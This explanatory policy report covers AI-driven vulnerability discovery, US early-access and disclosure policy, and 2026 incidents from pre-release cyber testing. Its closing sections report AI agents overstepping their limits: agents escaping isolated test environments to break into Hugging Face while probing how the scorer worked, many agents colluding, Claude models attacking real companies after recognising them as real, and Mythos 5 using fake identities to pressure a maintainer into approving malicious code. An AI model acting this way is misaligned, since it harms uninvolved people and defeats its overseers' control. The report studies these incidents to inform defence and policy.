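1. The model reads the code and reports that one function returns a patient's record without checking who is asking. It identifies the place in the code and explains how someone could take advantage of it.
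2. A reviewer compares this with the other reports and with public lists of known flaws, and merges any that have the same cause.
3. The reviewer sets up an isolated copy of the current version with invented patients, logs in as one of them and asks for another's record. If the record appears, the flaw is real.
4. The reviewer finds out whether an attacker could reach that function in a normal installation, or whether another part of the system would block the request first.
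5. Someone rates the severity, based on what an attacker would gain and what they would need to have already.
6. The program's maintainers repeat the test and agree, or explain why the program is supposed to behave that way.

The test in step 3 for a memory-handling flaw is usually an input that makes the program crash or access memory it should not. A working exploit is stronger proof, but it takes longer to write, and some real flaws never get one.

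In step 4, a reviewer may mistakenly accept a flaw that no attacker could reach, or reject one that becomes dangerous when combined with something else. CAISI nearly made the second mistake with ChatGPT Agent.

Without these checks, false positives can easily outnumber real flaws, even if the model is rarely wrong about any given piece of code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 contain a serious flaw. A model spots 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It reports 18 real flaws and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of its reports are correct. If its false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, it reports about 10 false flaws, and about 64% of all its reports are correct. Because serious flaws are rare, a model's usefulness can depend more on its false alarm rate than on how many flaws it catches.

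Developers can have a model check its own reports, which probably removes many of the bad ones. But a model that misunderstood the code the first time may misunderstand it the same way again. A test that triggers the flaw does not have this weakness.

Duplicates also inflate a count. If 40 parts of a program call one faulty function, a model that examines each part separately may report 40 flaws that a single correction would fix. Copied code is harder to count. If 200 programs each include their own copy of a faulty library, its maintainer has one flaw to fix but 200 teams have to replace their copies, so either number could be right, depending on the purpose of the count. Counts from different developers can therefore be compared only if each developer states how it counts duplicates.

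A figure like Anthropic's, which counts only flaws rated high or critical, depends heavily on accurate severity ratings. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7 and "critical" at 9. A model reading code may misrate a flaw because it doesn't know whether the function is normally exposed to the internet, or whether an attacker would first need an administrator's password. Overrating even a small share of less serious flaws can inflate the count considerably, because those flaws tend to be more common. If a scan found 20,000 medium flaws and 3,000 high ones, and the model rated 10% of the medium ones as high, it would report 5,000 high-severity flaws, 40% of which would actually be medium.

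People can correct such errors, but they are slow. If each finding took an expert half a day to check, 100 new findings a day would keep 50 experts busy every day. With a model like Mythos Preview, finding vulnerabilities may be the easiest part of defenders' work. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* treats it as only one part of the task, alongside deciding which vulnerabilities matter most and reducing the danger.

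Even a fully verified count of flaws does not show how many remain for attackers to find. One way to estimate this is to compare two independent searches. Suppose defenders confirm 600 serious flaws in some software, and a second team with a similar model confirms 500, of which 100 are also on the defenders' list. The defenders found 20% of the second team's flaws. If they also found about 20% of all the serious flaws, the total would be around 3,000.

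In practice, both teams would find the easiest flaws, so their findings would overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of the total would be too low. But an attacker would probably find the easiest flaws first too. The best measure of whether early access worked would therefore be the share of flaws later found by attackers that defenders had already fixed. This share is much harder to calculate than a raw count of flaws, but it would be far more informative.

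### What the NSA and CISA have said

When the order came out, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in Insurance Journal that giving the government a model is less directly useful than reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. He asked what the government planned to do with a model it received 30 days early.

The government has said little publicly about whether early access to AI models has helped it find real vulnerabilities. The Decoder reported that US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic employees were working with the NSA. The agencies could therefore have used very strong models to search for flaws, but the reporting doesn't show what they searched or what they found.

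On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would soon transform cyber attack and defence. They expected advanced hacking ability to become widely available within months. A senior NSA official and the acting head of CISA signed the statement, but CyberScoop noted that the agencies did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for their conclusion. They could have reached much the same view from UK AISI's published results.

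The NSA lists that statement on its website under frontier models, along with an advisory of 8 September that accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Both documents describe threats, and neither reports flaws that the agency discovered.

The agencies may have found vulnerabilities without disclosing them. An agency that discovered a hole in a military network would fix it quietly. It might report a flaw in a commercial product to the maker without asking for credit, and an intelligence agency might keep some flaws for its own use. In each case, outsiders could not tell whether the agency had searched at all.

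### Anthropic's lattice papers

Two announcements about cryptography came within three days of each other at the end of 2026, and many people took them for the same discovery. They differ in almost every respect that matters here:

| | Lattice papers, 30 November | Disclosures acknowledged on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | Anthropic, using unreleased Claude models | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
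| What it concerns | The mathematics behind some newer, quantum-resistant standards | Some cryptography already in use, which the agencies did not name |
| What outsiders can examine | Four papers | No technical details |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their lattices are "structured", meaning they have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the systems more efficient.

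One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Its advantage is asymptotic, so it appears only when the problem is very large. In an invented example, the old method needs 2^(n/4) steps for a problem of size n, and the new one needs 2^((log₂ n)³). The new method is far slower at size 256 (2⁵¹² steps against 2⁶⁴) but far faster at size 16,384 (2²⁷⁴⁴ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶). Such a result would interest mathematicians, but it would not make keys of size 256 any less safe.

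The real standards are on the safe side of that crossing point. Outside cryptographers judged in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from feasible. It would need a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the systems being replaced.

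The reviewers expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether improvements would ever make it practical. They advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems so that any one scheme is quick to replace. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in lattices without the extra pattern.

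In July, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. These results are not yet vulnerabilities in real products, but they are evidence that models can do original cryptanalysis.

Anthropic sent the lattice results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also gave drafts to the US government. The papers are now public, so anyone can check the mathematics.

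### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the matter with the companies and judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers.

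Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

The companies did not name the affected systems, and the government's advice does little to identify them. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and that none of them had been approved for such networks. The NSA even suggested a larger version of RSA, one of the older systems, as a stopgap where operators cannot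 yet upgrade.

Outside experts could therefore judge only the tone of the warnings, which varied. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat" on the same day that it and the other two agencies ruled out an immediate and widespread one. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Experts who spoke to Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

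These statements are easier to reconcile once one considers how long information has to stay secret, because even a distant threat can be a good reason to hurry. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them when a practical attack arrives, and the NSA believes such recording is already happening. Suppose that hospital records need to stay secret for 10 years, that a practical attack is 12 years away and that the hospital takes 6 years to change its encryption. A record sent today is safe because it only needs protection until year 10, but one sent five years from now, still under the old encryption, needs protection until year 15. If the hospital finishes in 2 years instead, all its records are safe. Some data is at risk whenever the time needed to upgrade plus the time the data must stay secret is longer than the time until the attack.

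Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. A June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems. Companies do not usually rush such an expensive upgrade without a reason, although both also had a public reputation to protect that week.

This is the most significant known case in which pre-release testing found real weaknesses, and the developers did the testing. Nothing in their account suggests that government evaluators, the classified benchmark or the 30-day window contributed to the discovery. The government helped afterwards to assess the danger, decide what to disclose and urge others to upgrade, so its access to the companies' findings mattered more here than its access to their models.

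Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also suggests that others will, though the joint statement does not make clear whether the two found the same ones. Both are keeping their methods secret and strengthening the safeguards on their models to prevent users from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards do not cover other developers' models, so the companies and the agencies want everyone to replace the affected systems before another model reaches the same ability.

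## From discovery to patch

Finding the missing check in the hospital's appointment program doesn't make patients' records safer until the hospital is running a corrected version. In the meantime, the discovery can increase the danger, because more people know about the flaw and could leak it.

After a flaw is found, someone has to report it to the program's maintainers, who confirm it and write a patch. Distributors then pass the patch on, and each user installs it. Early access to a model can give defenders more time for this work, but the government doesn't control most of it.

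### One Linux flaw, from report to installation

CVE-2026-98432 is a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many of the world's servers use. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) of 6 November explains that when a connection to a server carries certain rarely used options, the kernel can free the memory that holds them while another processor core is still reading it. An attacker who gets their own data into that memory in time can influence what the kernel does next. They don't need to log in, and they can try again if the attempt fails. The flaw goes back to version 4.4 and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

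Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the kernel vulnerability. Anthropic says its Claude model also wrote a working exploit that takes full control of some servers, which is about the strongest confirmation a maintainer can get that a bug is real. The patch changed four lines to make the kernel wait for every reader to finish before freeing the memory. The kernel's maintainers had fixed the stable versions by mid-October.

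The fix did not protect most users straight away. Companies usually get the kernel from a distributor, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which adapts the fix to its own versions. On 31 October, about two weeks after the fix became public, Ubuntu and Red Hat both still listed their systems as vulnerable. Once a distributor's patch arrives, an administrator has to install it and normally restart the machine, which may interrupt a service that people depend on.

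Attackers were already interested in the flaw. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that expose multipath TCP, the networking feature that Anthropic's exploit needs, and saw scanning that seemed to target the flaw. Some of those servers may already have been patched, and there was no sign of mass exploitation as of 6 November. Administrators who could not patch yet could turn the feature off and restart the affected services, or block the unusual packets at a firewall. Temporary protections like these are important for early access because defenders can often use them before a patch is ready.

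Writing patches can also cause delays. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days and produced 948 working exploits that turn an ordinary account into full control of a machine. In the same ten days, according to Hackaday, other contributors patched just over 100 kernel flaws of the same kind. At that rate, 948 patches would take about three months. The work could take less time, because several exploits may share one cause and OpenAI is submitting patches as well as reports. But a model can clearly find and prove flaws much faster than maintainers have been fixing them.

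### Keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready

Maintainers and researchers normally use "coordinated disclosure". The researcher reports the vulnerability privately to the maintainers, who write a patch, and distributors and security companies get advance notice under an embargo. Everyone then publishes at the same time. The labels that show who may see the information are not legally binding, so the arrangement depends on trust.

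Coordinated disclosure broke down at least twice in one week in October 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) of 30 October. Details of one flaw, php2shell, leaked a day early. The security company Akamai said a researcher then published a reconstruction before the patch existed, and that attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew there was anything to fix. In the other case, reports of several Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

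Including more organisations in an embargo lets more defenders prepare but also creates more opportunities for a leak. Any government scheme that collects unpatched flaws and shares them widely has this problem.

Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), which summarizes a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a working attack may follow a few days after disclosure, or in some cases minutes. But 45% of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

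American figures are little better. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which organisations have every reason to fix quickly. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days.

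### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is the Treasury-led clearinghouse that the executive order called for. The order required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, by 2 July 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It may still have started on time, because the White House (2026) said in the announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities.

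The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Open-source organisations and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The administration did not name them at the launch, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it expected Anthropic to participate.

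One of Gold Eagle's tasks is to "deconflict" scanning. If a bank, a power company and a federal agency all run an expensive model over the same open-source library, they may pay three times for one result and send its maintainers three reports of the same flaw. A clearinghouse could divide the work among them. CISA's description, as given in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, emphasises the more modest job of taking in reports, confirming them and merging duplicates. This saves maintainers time but doesn't avoid the cost of repeated scans.

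Some repetition is useful because different models miss different flaws, and the overlap between independent searches helps defenders estimate how many remain. Gold Eagle should probably prevent accidental duplication but arrange a second search of the most important software.

Confirmed reports go to software makers through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which CISA uses as its main disclosure tool. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a senior White House official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for vulnerabilities. This goes further than the order, which does not require the clearinghouse to use such models. But the announcement did not cover the separate early-access framework, as the law firm K&L Gates pointed out in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*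 (2026), so it left open whether Gold Eagle would get models during the 30-day window or only later.

Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. The day after the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well. The power to require action would not have helped much with the Linux flaw, because the Linux maintainers had already written the patch. It might help more with a company that refuses to repair an old product, or an operator that leaves a patch uninstalled for months.

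Organisations that report flaws also take risks. The Treasury had promised banks that their scan results would stay private and away from regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* finds that promise hard to reconcile with Gold Eagle's job of sharing findings across government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned about sharing sensitive vulnerabilities "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the collected information on unpatched flaws in critical systems, which would be extremely valuable to a thief.

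The launch announcement contained no count of flaws received, confirmed or patched, and no such figures appear to have come out since. Experts consulted in August for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to patch first. That role would be modest but useful. Outsiders could judge how well Gold Eagle performs it only if the Treasury published the number of confirmed flaws handled and the median time from report to patch. Publishing these figures would not reveal any unpatched flaws.

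### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA moved faster on its part of the order. On 10 June, eight days after President Trump signed it, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies which flaws to fix first. Agencies have to consider four questions:

- Can someone reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
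- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- How much control would a successful attack give?

If all four answers are the worst possible, the agency must fix the flaw within three days. It must also check whether an attacker has already broken in, because a patch generally does not remove one, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains. Three bad answers may be enough to trigger the three-day deadline, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks.

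The directive lets agencies postpone less dangerous fixes to make time for the urgent ones. CISA examined one large agency and found that only 1% of its vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If other agencies are similar, the three-day deadline is less demanding than it sounds. But an AI model that makes more attacks easy to automate would move more flaws into the three-day group.

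Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch that fast.

The criteria also have a gap when it comes to early access. A flaw that a government tester has just found with an unreleased model will not be in the catalogue, because nobody is known to have exploited it. It can therefore meet at most three of the four criteria, so it matters a great deal whether three are enough.

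### Rural hospitals and community banks

CISA's directives do not bind hospitals, banks or local utilities. The order directs CISA to make it easier for them to get security tools, including covered models, but does not guarantee them any specific service or dedicated funding. A separate provision directs officials to look for existing grants that could support the development of AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, but those grants would not directly help a hospital that needs someone to install patches.

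A small hospital would probably benefit more from a short list of confirmed flaws in products it owns, with instructions for protecting those products until a patch arrives, than from access to a strong model. It buys most of its software and may have no right to examine the code. Even if it found a flaw, it would have to wait for the software's maker to fix it. Using the list would also take much less expertise. In ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026), Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, likewise asked for timely intelligence and "practical mechanisms for coordinated response" for banks of all sizes, as well as effective tools.

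Small organisations will also find it hard to patch faster. Erik Nost, an analyst at Forrester, said in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* that typically only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet CISA's new timeline.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what limits defenders' use of AI. Its report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. The report says generative AI can find vulnerabilities in source code and search large amounts of network data quickly. But the experts also named obstacles, including cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, difficulty fitting the tools into existing systems, and too little sharing of data. There are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how good a generative model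 is at attack or defence, so a buyer such as a hospital has little basis for judging these tools.

Large organisations have capacity problems too. A ProjectDiscovery study, summarised by Help Net Security, found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or set aside reported vulnerabilities without fully verifying them, citing a lack of time. Sending these teams more unconfirmed reports from AI models could make the problem worse.

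GAO offers 16 policy options, which include sharing threat information better, checking the output of AI security tools before and during their use, requiring a person to authorise consequential actions, and making better use of basic security practices. In one of its examples, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Early access to a model would not have produced a patch for those weaknesses.

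### What 30 days are worth

The median of 43 days gives a rough estimate of how much a head start protects organisations. In the best case, defenders find a flaw and have a patch ready on the first day of the 30-day window. Since half of organisations take at least 43 days to install it everywhere, at least half are still exposed when the window closes.

If the same fraction of the remaining organisations installs the patch each day, the share still exposed after t days is 0.5^(t/43), or about 62% after 30 days. If defenders need ten of those days to find and confirm the flaw and get a patch written, only 20 remain for installation, and about 72% of organisations are still exposed at the end.

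However, the window closes when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the public may get it later. If public release comes six weeks after the window closes, organisations have 62 days to install a patch that was ready on day ten. The table also shows what would happen if the median fell to 14 days.

| Time between patch and release | Still exposed, 43-day median | Still exposed, 14-day median |
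|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 72% | 37% |
| 30 days | 62% | 23% |
| 62 days | 37% | 5% |

Cutting the median to 14 days would therefore help about as much as six more weeks of restricted release. A federal agency that met CISA's three-day deadline would have installed the patch by day 13, well before the window closed.

These percentages could be too high or too low. An organisation counts as exposed until it has patched its last machine, so the share of machines at risk is probably lower. But the median may cover only the flaws that organisations eventually fixed. In that case, if only 26% of cases ever get a complete fix and half of those take 43 days or more, at least 87% of cases remain open after 30 days.

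The calculation also assumes that the danger begins when the model is released. Attackers can start earlier by studying published patches, and some already have capable models of their own. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that advances in AI are likely to favour attackers in the near term. A head start is still useful, especially to large operators that patch quickly, but 30 days is too short to protect most organisations by patching alone.

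### Flaws the NSA might want to keep

The NSA helps defend American networks and also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence. If its testers use an unreleased model to find a flaw in a widely used router, the agency can tell the manufacturer, or it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The agency therefore has a reason not to disclose some of the flaws it finds.

An agency with early access to a model may learn of flaws before the government's defenders do. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access but CISA did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

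The government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that finds one submits it to a board that includes the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, State and Justice departments, the Pentagon and the CIA. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

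The charter favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw. The board has to weigh four kinds of consideration:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- **Operations:** how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, law enforcement or military purposes, and whether there is another way to get the same result.
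- **Commerce:** how the government's relations with industry would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- **International relations:** how the decision would affect other countries' dealings with the United States.

The board can also choose a compromise, such as keeping the flaw secret but advising some organisations on how to protect themselves. Each year it has to reconsider every flaw it is keeping secret.

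Two exceptions could matter for early access. Nondisclosure agreements with companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government reveals. The process also excludes flaws that are meant for rapid disclosure and come from outside researchers or the response to an attack.

The charter's definition does not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by models, so it seems to cover discoveries by NSA testers. However, the executive order does not mention the process, and the early-access framework, which could settle the matter, is unpublished. The order requires nondisclosure terms for early access to protect the developer's model, but badly drafted terms might also keep the government from telling a third company about a flaw the model found. A developer could avoid this by insisting on a clause requiring every such flaw to be reported to the maker of the affected software.

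Reports to Gold Eagle that are meant for disclosure probably fall under the exception for outside researchers, so the intelligence agencies would have no formal chance to block them. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, helps run Gold Eagle. The launch announcement did not say whether the NSA sees reports before a patch exists, when it could still exploit the vulnerabilities.

The case for keeping some flaws secret is that intelligence agencies need ways into the systems of hostile governments and terrorists, and each disclosure permanently removes one. Disclosing a flaw that nobody else is likely to find may do little for security. It may even do temporary harm, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch and use it against organisations that have not yet installed the patch.

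Opponents of keeping vulnerabilities secret point out that everyone who uses the product stays vulnerable, including the country's own citizens, and that the agency may lose control of the secret. EternalBlue, a Windows exploit widely attributed to the NSA, leaked in April 2017. Criminals and states then used it, including in the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals that May. Microsoft had published a patch in March, so the episode is evidence of the risks of slow patching as well as of secrecy.

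Strong AI models weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because they make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. To illustrate with invented rates, if the chance of someone else finding a flaw is 5% a year, it has a 95% chance of remaining secret until the board's next yearly review. If the chance is 10% a month, the flaw has only about a 28% chance of remaining secret that long. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months, so a flaw that the NSA can find only with an unreleased model may be within many people's reach before the board looks at it again.

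Even if the board decides to disclose a disputed flaw, review and notification could use up nearly the whole 30-day window before anyone begins to write a patch. The charter gives agencies five business days to respond to a submission and seven more for talks if they disagree, and it sets a goal of notifying the maker within seven business days of a decision.

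## Security incidents that pre-release testing missed or caused

Early access can help defenders only if testers can run a powerful model without causing damage. In 2026, AI agents in several cyber tests attacked companies and people unconnected to the tests. Outsiders can also use these incidents to check the tests, by comparing what evaluators had measured with what the models later did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

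Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and the agents got out of an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

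The agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

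Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

According to early reports, including one in Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any obtained improperly. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

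The early-access scheme would probably not have covered the main model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The company could have volunteered the model for assessment, but the NSA's benchmark would have measured hacking ability, which OpenAI was already measuring when the incident occurred. Testing caused the harm in this case, because the test gave the agents both their goal and their reason to attack.

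Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs of this behaviour that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed cyber testing three days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

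The agents also found zero-days in other companies' software, and OpenAI reported one of them to the maker on 6 July. Early access is supposed to give defenders this ability to find vulnerabilities, but the agents used it without permission.

### Misconfigured tests at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six involved test environments run by Irregular. According to the instructions, the environments had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left them connected.

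In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

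The two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of these incidents was in April. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had that chance of such an attack, a tester who made 122 runs would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing one. But the rate depends heavily on how often a model can reach the internet, so it is weak evidence of what a model will do once it is online.

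On 4 August OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Meta has disclosed incidents involving its coding model, but gives no details.

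The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That explains well how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. The problem also matters to governments, because UK AISI has worked with Irregular, and any agency that shares a supplier with the developers may be affected by that supplier's mistakes.

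A government had probably tested the models in some of these cases. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Mythos 5.1, launched in September, was the first Anthropic model that AISI had no chance to test before release. This implies that AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but no published result from those tests predicted that the models would attack real companies.

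Anthropic wrote in September that its own pre-release auditing also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without those exercises did slightly worse in tests of behaviour, but the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

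Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Later it reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and found that the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

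### AISI's tests on the live internet

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, while comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with live internet access and their cyber classifiers off. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

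Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 20% of runs would have about a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it left behind. Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. The 9 in 43 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this working alone.

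AISI's set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds, and AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term fits because the agents pursued the goal AISI had given them by means it had not intended.

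A government test directly caused this incident. The test was not designed to measure whether models overstep their limits, so it revealed the behaviour by accident. AISI later studied the behaviour deliberately, with simulated targets.

### What the tests got right

Ability tests gave no specific warning of any of these incidents, which could mean they are an inadequate guide to danger. A more favourable reading is that they measured models' abilities accurately and were never meant to measure what models would do unasked.

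The record mostly supports the second reading. Two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, an official who read AISI's results in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) had good reason to believe that a model as strong as Mythos Preview could break into a real company.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in how ability is measured. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A benchmark that scores each agent separately would underestimate what the group can do. An attacker could deliberately set up such a group, so the NSA would need to test groups as well as single agents.

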